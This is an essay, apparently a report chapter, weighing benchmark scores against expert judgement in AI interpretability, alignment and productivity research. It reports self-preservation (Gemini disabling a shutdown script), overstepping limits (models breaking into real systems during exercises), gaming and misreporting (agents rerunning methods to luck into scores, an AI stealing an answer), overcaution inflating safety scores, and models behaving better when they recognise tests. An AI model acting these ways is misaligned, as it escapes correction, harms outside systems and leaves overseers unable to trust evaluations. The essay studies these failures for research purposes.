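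Lotfi and colleagues argue that researchers who must beat a benchmark record to publish or get funding will drop ideas that can't yet do so, before anybody finds a use for them. They call this effect an "exaptation tax", and expect it to be stronger in alignment research, where people haven't agreed on what success would be. A new approach also starts at a disadvantage because its rivals have had years of tuning, well-tested software and suitable hardware. The new approach's inventors must build much of this again before a comparison is fair.

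Koch and Peterson's examples include the decline of neural networks in the late 1990s. Support vector machines, which classify examples by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups, did better on the benchmarks of the time, and researchers turned to them. But Koch and Peterson say that neural networks lost favour largely because they were hard to train. They ran slowly on ordinary processors, and researchers often had to try several times before one worked. Support vector machines also had attractive mathematical guarantees, which would have given a reviewer who cared about theory and ignored benchmarks even more reason to prefer them.

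Before there were any benchmarks, an argument between experts did at least as much damage to research on neural networks as benchmarks did later. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simple networks of the day could not solve a certain class of easy problems. The proof didn't apply to networks with more layers, but there was little interest in the whole approach until the mid-1980s. In 2012, the sceptics came back because of results on a benchmark.

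Machine translation gives more support to the idea that benchmarks can delay progress by steering researchers away from approaches that score poorly at first. According to Lotfi and colleagues, researchers had tried translating with neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014. They concede that benchmarks eventually proved the neural approach right, and say it became competitive only after computers, data and training methods had improved. Statistical systems probably did translate better in 2000, as benchmarks then indicated. Part of the 17-year wait may have happened because researchers gave up on an approach they could have improved, but nobody has separated that delay from the wait for faster computers.

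Translation researchers also developed attention, a technique that lets a model give more weight to some words in a passage than to others. It became the basis of today's language models and later helped to predict the shapes of proteins. Lotfi and colleagues credit attention to the separate community of computational linguists, who kept their own problems and standards. But that community was among the first to adopt benchmarks, and DARPA used them for translation, among other tasks. The case is therefore good evidence for keeping several research communities with different problems, but much weaker evidence that they should do without shared tests.

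The third example is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper didn't claim that its images were better than those from existing methods, and one reviewer doubted it was strong enough for the conference. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. Benchmarks already had great influence by then, two years after AlexNet's victory. If anything, the paper's acceptance shows that reviewers could still recognise a promising idea without a record score.

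All of these ideas eventually succeeded, so they can be evidence that benchmarks delay ideas, but not that benchmarks destroy them. Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the ideas that were lost. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite research that found the range of topics in AI has stagnated, although they acknowledge that computing costs and the structure of the industry contributed.

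The comparison with species leaves out the downside of protecting bad ideas. Suppose reviewers reject 100 papers because none beats the best published score, and five of them would have proved important within twenty years. A conference that accepted all 100 would give 95 places to work that led nowhere. That could be worthwhile if one of the five contained an idea as important as neural networks, but not if other people would soon have found the same ideas. Rediscovery does happen. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, appeared in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, Paul Werbos applied it to neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart and his collaborators made it famous in 1986.

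Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences keep benchmarks but score papers in more than one way. For example, one ranking could reward novelty and another performance, and the conference would accept the best papers from each. A reviewer could then point out that a method fails to beat the record without that alone causing the paper to be rejected. Lotfi and colleagues also suggest supporting unproven lines of work for a limited time and then checking the results. They admit that they can't tell in advance which ignored ideas deserve attention. After ten years, a conference that used both rankings could check which one had led it to accept more of the papers that people still used.

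## What can scores hide in interpretability and alignment research?

Translation researchers could usually agree on which of two translations was better, so they had a fair idea of what their benchmarks should reward. Researchers in two younger fields, interpretability and alignment, have less basis for deciding this. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying what happens inside it. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, honestly and safely. In both fields, a score can improve for months without bringing researchers closer to these aims.

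### Measuring before anyone knows what to look for

In 1973, the statistician Frank Anscombe published four datasets, each with 11 pairs of numbers. In all four, *x* has a mean of 9, *y* has a mean of 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82 and the best-fitting line is *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. Their graphs look very different. The first shows points scattered loosely around a straight line, and the second shows a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a line and one is far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same value of *x*, and a single distant point creates the whole correlation.

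In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Olah and Jermyn use Anscombe's quartet to argue that interpretability researchers trust summary numbers too soon. A number that summarises rich data hides most of what the data contain. Researchers in a mature science can accept this because they have learned what their standard measurements leave out. Interpretability researchers still disagree about whether it makes sense to describe a model in terms of "features", the concepts it supposedly represents.

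They also don't know which hypotheses to test. A physicist can test general relativity against a rival theory of gravity by measuring a number that the two theories predict differently. This works because one of the two is probably right. A physicist in the 1800s who wanted to know why the Sun shines couldn't have done this, because nobody had thought of nuclear reactions. Even if she had measured the Sun's heat very precisely, she could only have picked the best of several wrong theories. One number can help researchers choose between a few known hypotheses, but it carries too little information to suggest a new one.

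Olah and Jermyn's last step concerns rigour. Some papers define a metric, claim that it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it carefully. Their error bars show how precisely the researchers measured the metric, but not whether it tracks the property at all, which is the weak point. Olah and Jermyn call this "cargo-cult science", the physicist Richard Feynman's phrase for work that copies the outward form of research. They think it is common partly because a paper with familiar charts is easy to defend, even when nobody has checked what the charts measure.

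Olah and Jermyn don't want researchers to give up numbers. They expect good metrics in interpretability to grow out of observation, just as doctors could count white blood cells only after biologists had discovered cells.

### A better score and worse features

Their example from their own work is the sparse autoencoder. When a language model processes a word, many of its neurons activate, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite this activity as a mixture of a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as website addresses, so a researcher can see which concepts the model was using. The method is also known as dictionary learning.

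Researchers usually judge an autoencoder by two measures, sparsity and reconstruction. Sparsity is the average number of features active at once, and fewer is better. Reconstruction is how closely the rewritten activity matches the original. Researchers can check this by putting the rewritten activity back into the model and measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text remains, known as the "loss recovered". Using more features makes reconstruction easier, so a new design counts as an improvement if it does better on one measure without getting worse on the other.

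To keep the number of active features low, the standard training method charges a penalty in proportion to each feature's activity, *x*. This has an unwanted effect called shrinkage, in which the autoencoder reports features as weaker than they really are to save on the penalty. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn and three colleagues described their attempt to cure shrinkage with another penalty:

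standard penalty: *A* × *x*

tanh penalty: (*A* ÷ *B*) × tanh(*B* × *x*)

*A* and *B* are constants that the researchers choose, and tanh is a curve that rises from zero and then flattens out. The two penalties are almost the same for a barely active feature, and both rise by about *A* per unit of activity. As the feature becomes very active, the tanh penalty levels off at *A* ÷ *B*. Further activity then adds almost nothing to the penalty, so it no longer pushes the autoencoder to understate how active the feature is.

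The new autoencoders scored better on sparsity and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But the researchers inspected the features and found them much harder to interpret. They traced the problem to features that were active too often, in some cases more than 10% of the time.

The sparsity measure couldn't reveal this because it is an average. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 features, each active on 1% of words, so an average of ten are active on each word. If 50 features are active on 20% of words and the other 950 never are, the average is still ten. But a feature that is active on a fifth of all words probably doesn't stand for any one concept. The researchers tried many values of *A* and *B* and several changes to the design, then gave up on the idea.

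A few months later, Anthropic tested two other designs that reduced shrinkage and produced more of these very active features. This time, the researchers scored 100 features by hand, from 1 to 5, for consistency and complexity, without knowing which design each came from. They found no discernible difference between the new designs and the old one. Very active features were mostly unreadable when the autoencoder used 100 features at a time, but they looked much better when it used only 20. The team concluded that the tanh features "may not have been as pathological as previously thought", at least in very sparse autoencoders with many features.

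The team rejected the metric's result after inspecting the features, then partly reversed that decision after a more careful inspection. The second inspection was better because the graders couldn't favour a design, though the team had to hide the features' weaker activations because they would have revealed which design was which. The team also thought none of its tests measured what mattered most, which was whether the features would help someone debug or steer a model.

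### What counts as seeing something

Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself with qualitative research". As a safeguard, they propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too rich for chance or the instrument to have produced. For example, Robert Hooke drew the cells he saw under his microscope in the 1660s. A faulty lens might have explained a blur or a flare, but not rows of tiny compartments. His drawing would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and reported only this one.

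Researchers also have to rule out every other source of the pattern. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced a model's answer. Some of these maps look detailed, but much of the detail comes from the photograph, so it isn't clear that they reveal anything about the model.

The test can show that a pattern is real without showing what it means. In the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, researchers discuss a neuron that activates when a model reads French. One of them accepts the pattern but doubts that this is a "French neuron", since it might do something more specific that comes up only in French text. Models have several such neurons, and they can't all have the same function.

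The researchers also disagree about how much of a model's performance an explanation must account for. To measure this, they can replace part of a model with the behaviour their explanation predicts and see how much performance remains, compared with disabling that part. On this scale, even GPT-2 Small, a weak model from 2019, is most of the way to GPT-4. So an explanation that accounts for 90% of GPT-4's performance might cover only the grammar and common phrases that GPT-2 had already learned. One participant estimated that an explanation of less than about 98% would leave GPT-4 performing like its predecessor, GPT-3.5, but had not double-checked the figure. Another replied that the differences that matter for safety may lie in a few crucial places, which a partial explanation could still cover, but we can't tell from the percentage whether it does.

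### Giving researchers a task they can fail

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind also regrets relying on the usual measures of sparse autoencoders, but it proposes a different kind of measurement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team says it spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and found designs with better reconstruction for the same sparsity. It couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered, because perfect reconstruction seemed out of reach and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

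The team learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. It had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing unwanted knowledge from models. They were useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has facts about. The team decided that these results didn't justify so much of the field's effort, and cut back its own work on autoencoders.

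It now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks that stand in for a goal researchers can't yet test directly. A proxy task is good enough if success on it would convince the researchers that they had made progress. In one example, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model and asked colleagues to discover it. The colleagues had to understand the model to succeed, and the researchers who had planted the goal could check their answer.

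A prediction can serve the same purpose. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of mathematics problems, which looked like self-preservation. Researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused the model. If so, a clearer prompt should fix the problem. When they told Gemini that shutting down took absolute priority, it always complied.

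The team warns that Goodhart's law applies to proxy tasks too. If the test cases for a lie detector all come from a model that writes "I should lie now" before it lies, the detector can get a perfect score by looking for that sentence, but it will miss a model that lies without writing it.

Olah and Jermyn would probably accept most of this. Neither team would now choose an autoencoder just for its better reconstruction and sparsity, but they differ on whether to look at the features next or try to do something with them. Jack Lindsey, who leads another team at Anthropic, finds tasks useful for confirming a discovery but not much help in making one. A project he supervised began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and had no clear goal for a month or two. The researchers eventually found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent its role as an assistant,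 and only then had something to test, such as whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate.

The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work this way because he has excellent research taste and is among the first to look inside new models, where there is a lot left to find. Most researchers don't have that access, and the team advises them to decide in advance how long they will explore, and to stop if they can't find a task that confirms their ideas. The team itself aims for two weeks, though it says the right length varies.

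Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and helped create several popular benchmarks, puts even more weight on measurement. In the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, he argues that people who want AI researchers to work on a safety problem must give them a metric for it. The metric should be a single number, since nobody can keep a dozen slightly different ones in mind, and the test should be long enough to detect a 1% improvement, which usually takes a few thousand examples. Hendrycks also opposes using people to score the answers, because it is expensive and he takes it as a sign that the designers have no clear idea of what good performance is.

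Olah and Jermyn could agree with that diagnosis and conclude that it is too early for a benchmark. Hendrycks accepts that turning a vague idea into a number is the hardest part of making a benchmark, and suggests first collecting the phrases researchers use to explain the idea. He also says that solving a benchmark doesn't solve the underlying problem. A popular metric would attract more people to interpretability, but in early 2024 they could easily all have ended up working on tanh penalties. Hendrycks's case for benchmarks is stronger for failures that people can already recognise, such as a model explaining how to make a weapon.

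### What "aligned" is supposed to mean

Lotfi and colleagues doubt that benchmarks that worked for capabilities will work for alignment. People have to decide what counts as an aligned, interpretable or safe model, and they disagree. By contrast, whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is asking, and the rules of Go determine who has won.

As one example, Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Chouldechova that reasonable standards of fairness can be incompatible. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default, and applies it to two groups of 100 people:

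| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Defaulters the model flags | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Reliable applicants it flags by mistake | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |

The model catches the same share of defaulters in both groups, and the same share of the applicants it flags in each group default. But a reliable applicant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group. If the groups default at different rates, no imperfect model can make all three percentages equal across them. Anyone who builds a fairness benchmark has to choose which of them to give up, and can't settle that choice by collecting more data.

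Lotfi and colleagues add that decades of use have shown that capability benchmarks roughly track real progress, while nobody has shown this for alignment benchmarks. They may draw the contrast too sharply, though. METR's maintainers sometimes rejected working patches because of their style, so "good code" also depends on what people want. And some safety questions have plain answers, such as whether a model deleted a user's files without permission. The argument is most convincing for broad verdicts like "this model is aligned", which combine many such facts with a decision about which matter.

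### Models that notice the test

Even if everyone agreed on what to measure, a model might behave differently when tested. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Google DeepMind recounts that the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them.

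Lindsey's team found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with thinking it was being tested. When they subtracted that pattern while the model ran, the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them.

Neither figure measures how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. The 0% comes from tests the model could recognise, and the 8% from a model that researchers had altered. The alteration only partly removed the problem and could have had side effects. Several other patterns stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't make it misbehave, so its silence about tests wasn't enough to show how it would act. Lindsey also warns against choosing a pattern because it produces more misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour would then be a target and no longer evidence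 of anything.

A model that thinks it is in a test can also behave worse. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic then recreated the incident in a simulation. Two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, but whenever they did, they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for how they would behave on the real internet. The company's audits before release had not found misalignment this severe.

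### Automated researchers and the number they climb

An AI agent that tries hundreds of ideas in alignment needs a way to tell which worked, and people can't examine every result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave such agents a score to improve. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

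For each failure, the agents worked against three to five benchmarks, or separate parts of one. On each, they earned the share of the possible improvement that they had achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the shares closed on each benchmark with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent had to improve on every benchmark to score above zero.

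Chen and colleagues then checked whether the gains went beyond those benchmarks. For each failure, they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. They also ran audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores the worst behaviour. The selected methods improved almost all of these results and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

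The researchers also tried giving the agents only one benchmark. For prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark the agents could see. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the problem was mostly solved. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, almost none of the gains carried over to other tests either.

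A model can also look safer simply by refusing more requests. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring version reached 48.02, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best acceptable version scored 21.61. The researchers had expected this problem and set a limit on refusals in advance, but they could set limits only for side effects they had thought of.

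Their check on general ability was weaker. They tested each model on 200 to 300 questions in each of three areas, mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, and rejected a method only if a score had clearly fallen. With so few questions, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. It is hard to attribute all ten drops to luck, even though some of the methods share a starting model. They acknowledge in the appendix that the check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged", but in the summary they report only that the methods largely preserved the models' abilities.

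For two failures, the researchers ran Petri audits on methods from different parts of the agents' ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came between the bottom and the middle. The winning method for deception did no better than an average one. Chen and colleagues stress that four methods per failure are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect this result if luck explains more of the differences near the top, as in the example of the 100 systems.

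The same caution applies to the comparison with people. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose ideas. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap on deception, with the average human proposal, which closed 20%. The agents' lead over the best human idea was only 20%. The human researchers also couldn't test or revise their proposals, while the agents' best method was selected from about 150 attempts.

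A monitoring model found cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to get a higher score by luck. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. The monitor could read the agents' reasoning, though, and Anthropic notes that it might catch less cheating if future models stop writing such plans down.

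In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Both figures come from Petri. In the main study, Petri was an independent check because nobody had used it to choose the methods, but in this experiment the agents were optimising the Petri score. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model more likely to recognise tests or to refuse harmless requests, which guards against two known ways to inflate the score. Finding out whether the two versions are really that close would require comparing them on an audit that the agents had never tried to improve.

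## Is expert judgement a better guide than a score?

Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1950s, and the formulas have usually done as well or better. This is a reason for caution about letting experts overrule scores more often, even though experts sometimes catch problems that scores miss. For example, Anthropic's researchers inspected their features and saw problems that an improved score did not reflect, and software maintainers rejected patches that had passed every test.

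### Experts against equations

In a 1954 book, the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting an outcome, such as a student's grades or a patient's recovery, from a set of facts. In the clinical method, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps talks to colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. In the statistical method, later also called mechanical, somebody puts the facts into an equation. Meehl had only about 20 studies to draw on, and by his count the equation did about as well as the experts or better in all but one. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that across 136 studies, equations were almost always at least as accurate as experts.

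*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of these studies, which concerned human health and behaviour. On average, the equations were about 10% more accurate than the experts. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl wrote in a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, that no more than 5% of the studies had favoured the experts.

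That leaves many studies in which the two did about equally well, so equations don't always beat experts. But an equation is cheaper than an expert and isn't affected by fatigue, which is a reason to use one even when the two are equally accurate. The outsiders in Porter's history who preferred a rule to an expert's opinion may have had good reason to.

### Why crude formulas do well

A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally choose the weights that best fit past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the American psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even "improper" models, whose weights are chosen some other way, predict better than experts' intuition, and that giving every fact the same weight works well.

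*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes a model that predicted whether couples were happy from how often they had sex minus how often they argued. All 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of the 30 happy couples did the reverse, so the model was right about 40 of the 42. The sample was tiny, though later small studies had similar results. Harford adds that the counting can itself cause trouble, and gives the example of a woman who did the sum and decided to file for divorce.

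An example shows why equal weights reduce accuracy so little. Suppose two facts are unrelated and measured on the same scale, and the ideal formula counts the first twice as heavily as the second. A formula that counts them equally will still have a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal one. If the ideal formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.60 with the real outcome, the equal-weight formula's will have a correlation of 0.57.

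In practice nobody knows the ideal weights. Statisticians estimate them from a limited number of past cases, and the estimates reflect chance features of that sample. Daniel Kahneman, in a passage Cook quotes, gives this as the reason equal weights often do better than fitted ones on new cases.

### The same facts, different answers

Experts lose to such crude formulas largely because people are inconsistent. A formula returns the same prediction whenever it is given the same facts, but a doctor may judge them differently the second time because she is tired or has just seen a worse case.

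Suppose a formula's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with how patients later fare. A doctor weighs the facts exactly as the formula does on average, but her judgement also varies at random. Call the formula's prediction *F* and her random variation *e*. Then:

doctor's correlation = formula's correlation × √[Var(*F*) ÷ (Var(*F*) + Var(*e*))]

If the two variances are equal, her correlation with the outcome falls to 0.42. Four such doctors who judged separately and averaged their answers would reach 0.54, because their random variations would partly cancel.

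This assumes that the doctor's departures from the formula are pure noise, when some of them might be insight. Researchers have tested this by fitting a formula to an expert's past predictions and then replacing the expert with the formula. The formula keeps the expert's usual habits but leaves out any insight into particular cases. Dawes (1972) reports in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that such formulas had beaten the experts they imitated, so in those studies, at least, the experts' departures did more harm than good. Dawes also reports that linear models with random weights could beat the experts.

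Experts also disagree with one another. *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an insurance company that had several underwriters price the same cases. Its executives expected any two underwriters to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55%, so if one underwriter asked for $7,250, another would typically ask for $12,750.

There are signs of this in AI evaluation. The maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged years before, although their standards may also have changed. If the laboratory manager asks one engineer which version of a model writes better code, the answer may depend more on the engineer than on the difference between the versions.

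### An experiment on programmers

A 2025 METR experiment showed how wrong experienced people can be about AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks that their project needed and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly chose which tasks the programmers could use AI for. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each of the 246 tasks took.

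The researchers calculated the effect as:

effect = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative number means that AI saved time. The researchers also paid outside experts for accurate forecasts.

| Source of estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The programmers, before the tasks | −24% |
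| The programmers, after the study | −20% |
| The measured result | +19% |

AI slowed the programmers down, but they finished the study believing that it had sped them up. The recordings show that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them, which may explain the slowdown. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

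The study was small, and METR later gave the 95% confidence interval as 2% to 39% slower. These programmers also knew their projects unusually well, so the AI had less to contribute. Becker and colleagues warn that a newcomer to a project, or someone starting a small one, might well save time with AI.

But the programmers predicted fairly well how long each task would take. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, and the researchers used them to adjust the results. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer in the raw data, but those tasks were slightly harder by the programmers' own estimates. Adjusting for this reduced the figure to 19%.

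The trial's measurements corrected the programmers' impressions, but they don't favour benchmarks over judgement. Benchmark scores had also made the tools look good, and Becker and colleagues took the slowdown as evidence that AI was less capable in real work than its scores suggested. When METR later had an AI agent attempt some of the trial's tasks by itself, a reviewer had to correct the test results. According to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), the agent's code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

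### When the experiment stopped working

Newer tools probably do save time, but METR struggled to measure how much. It started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that the returning programmers were now 18% faster with AI (between 38% faster and 9% slower) and the new ones 4% faster (between 15% faster and 9% slower), but both ranges include no effect.

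METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten two-hour tasks. AI would halve the time needed for five of them and make no difference to the others, saving 25% overall. If she keeps the first five out of the study, it will measure no saving.

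METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Other programmers were running several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any single task had taken. METR learned about these problems, which the confidence intervals did not reflect, by interviewing and surveying the programmers.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, the programmers had some idea of where AI would help, even if they were wrong about how much.

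METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI (METR, 2026). When asked how much more valuable their work had become, respondents gave lower answers, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for tasks that weren't worth doing before. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see public work from only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group, possibly because they remembered the first trial.

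A still larger gap appeared in November 2026, when METR published a review of Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Yet since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen only 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

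These two numbers measure different things. If every programmer worked 12 times as fast, the company might still have to wait for its computers to finish training a model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, both for this kind of reason and because people had answered them with little effort. It also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and could exaggerate real progress.

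This time, some experts had expected too little. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. We therefore can't correct expert opinion about AI by always assuming that it overestimates progress. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers couldn't fully check the measurement and had to trust METR's judgement.

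### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman is known for documenting errors of judgement. Gary Klein, another psychologist, studied people such as firefighters who make good decisions under pressure. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together to find out where they disagreed, and mostly agreed. They hold that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must be predictable enough to have patterns to learn, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, call this the consensus in the field.

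These conditions may explain why METR's programmers judged some things well and others badly. They had finished hundreds of tasks and seen how long each took. But nobody does the same task twice, once with AI and once without, so they had never learned from ordinary work how much time the tools saved.

The hospital's buyer has even less to learn from. She may choose software for summarising notes only once every few years, and the products will have changed by the next purchase. The doctors can judge individual summaries better than she can, because they can compare each one with the notes and sometimes find out later that it left out something important.

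The studies behind the objection also had advantages that AI evaluators often lack, including a known outcome to predict in each case. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) discusses Pennsylvania's parole system, where officials can later look up whether a released prisoner committed another crime, and can use thousands of old cases to check any method of prediction. Nobody has thousands of past releases of highly capable AI models with a record of the harm each caused, and the next model may behave differently from the last.

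But having nothing to check against is no reason to prefer judgement. Without a known outcome, we can't show that a formula beats an expert or that the expert is any good. The expert has also had no outcomes to learn from, so their confidence is little evidence that they are right.

The formulas that beat the experts predicted something people cared about, such as a student's grades, and researchers checked the predictions. A benchmark score usually hasn't passed that kind of check. Until it does, Meehl's evidence gives us no reason to prefer it to the hospital's doctors.

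### A broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which a person should overrule a good formula. The formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but we know he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for this, so we should ignore its prediction. The encyclopedia article *Paul E. Meehl* explains that the example works because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had such clear information.

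People tend to overrule formulas too often. In a 1989 review of studies in which clinicians could overrule a formula, Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that the clinicians made too many exceptions and spoiled more predictions than they corrected.

Suppose a formula makes 100 yes-or-no predictions and gets 80 right. A reviewer corrects three of its errors because she knows a decisive fact about each case, which brings the total to 83. She also reverses ten other predictions on a hunch. If the formula is as accurate on these ten as it is overall, it was right about eight of them, so she loses eight and gains two. She ends up with 77 right, three fewer than the formula alone.

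AI evaluators sometimes find a specific fact that justifies overriding a score. When METR's reviewers could verify from a transcript that GPT-5.6 Sol had stolen an answer, they had a good reason to distrust the success recorded for that run. An engineer's sense that a model "feels worse" is much weaker evidence. It might justify another test, but it probably shouldn't reverse a ranking based on thousands of tasks.

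### What to leave to a rule

The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue that experts would sometimes do better to replace their own judgement with a formula that a clever eight-year-old could calculate. They add that discovering such a formula takes some expertise. People are fairly good at deciding which facts to look at, but much worse at combining them.

Dawes gives the example of choosing a bullet for the Denver police. The police and their critics had been arguing about particular bullets. Researchers had ballistics experts rate each bullet for stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, and then added the ratings with equal weights. A formula could add the ratings, but only after someone had decided that those three things mattered. Because that decision was partly about values, data on bullets alone could not have settled it.

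The hospital's buyer could divide the work in the same way. She and the doctors would decide what matters, such as missed allergies, invented diagnoses and the time it takes to check a summary. Several doctors would rate the same summaries separately, without knowing which product had written them, and a spreadsheet would combine the ratings. She would also have to decide whether to simply add the ratings, because quick, readable summaries could then make up for missed allergies. To prevent that, she might reject any product that misses more than a set number of allergies.

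After that, she should usually accept the result, even if she liked another vendor's demonstration better. But she should still ask what the ratings leave out. If the vendor replaced the underlying model a week after the test, for example, the doctors rated software that the hospital will never use.

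## Which decisions can a benchmark score support?

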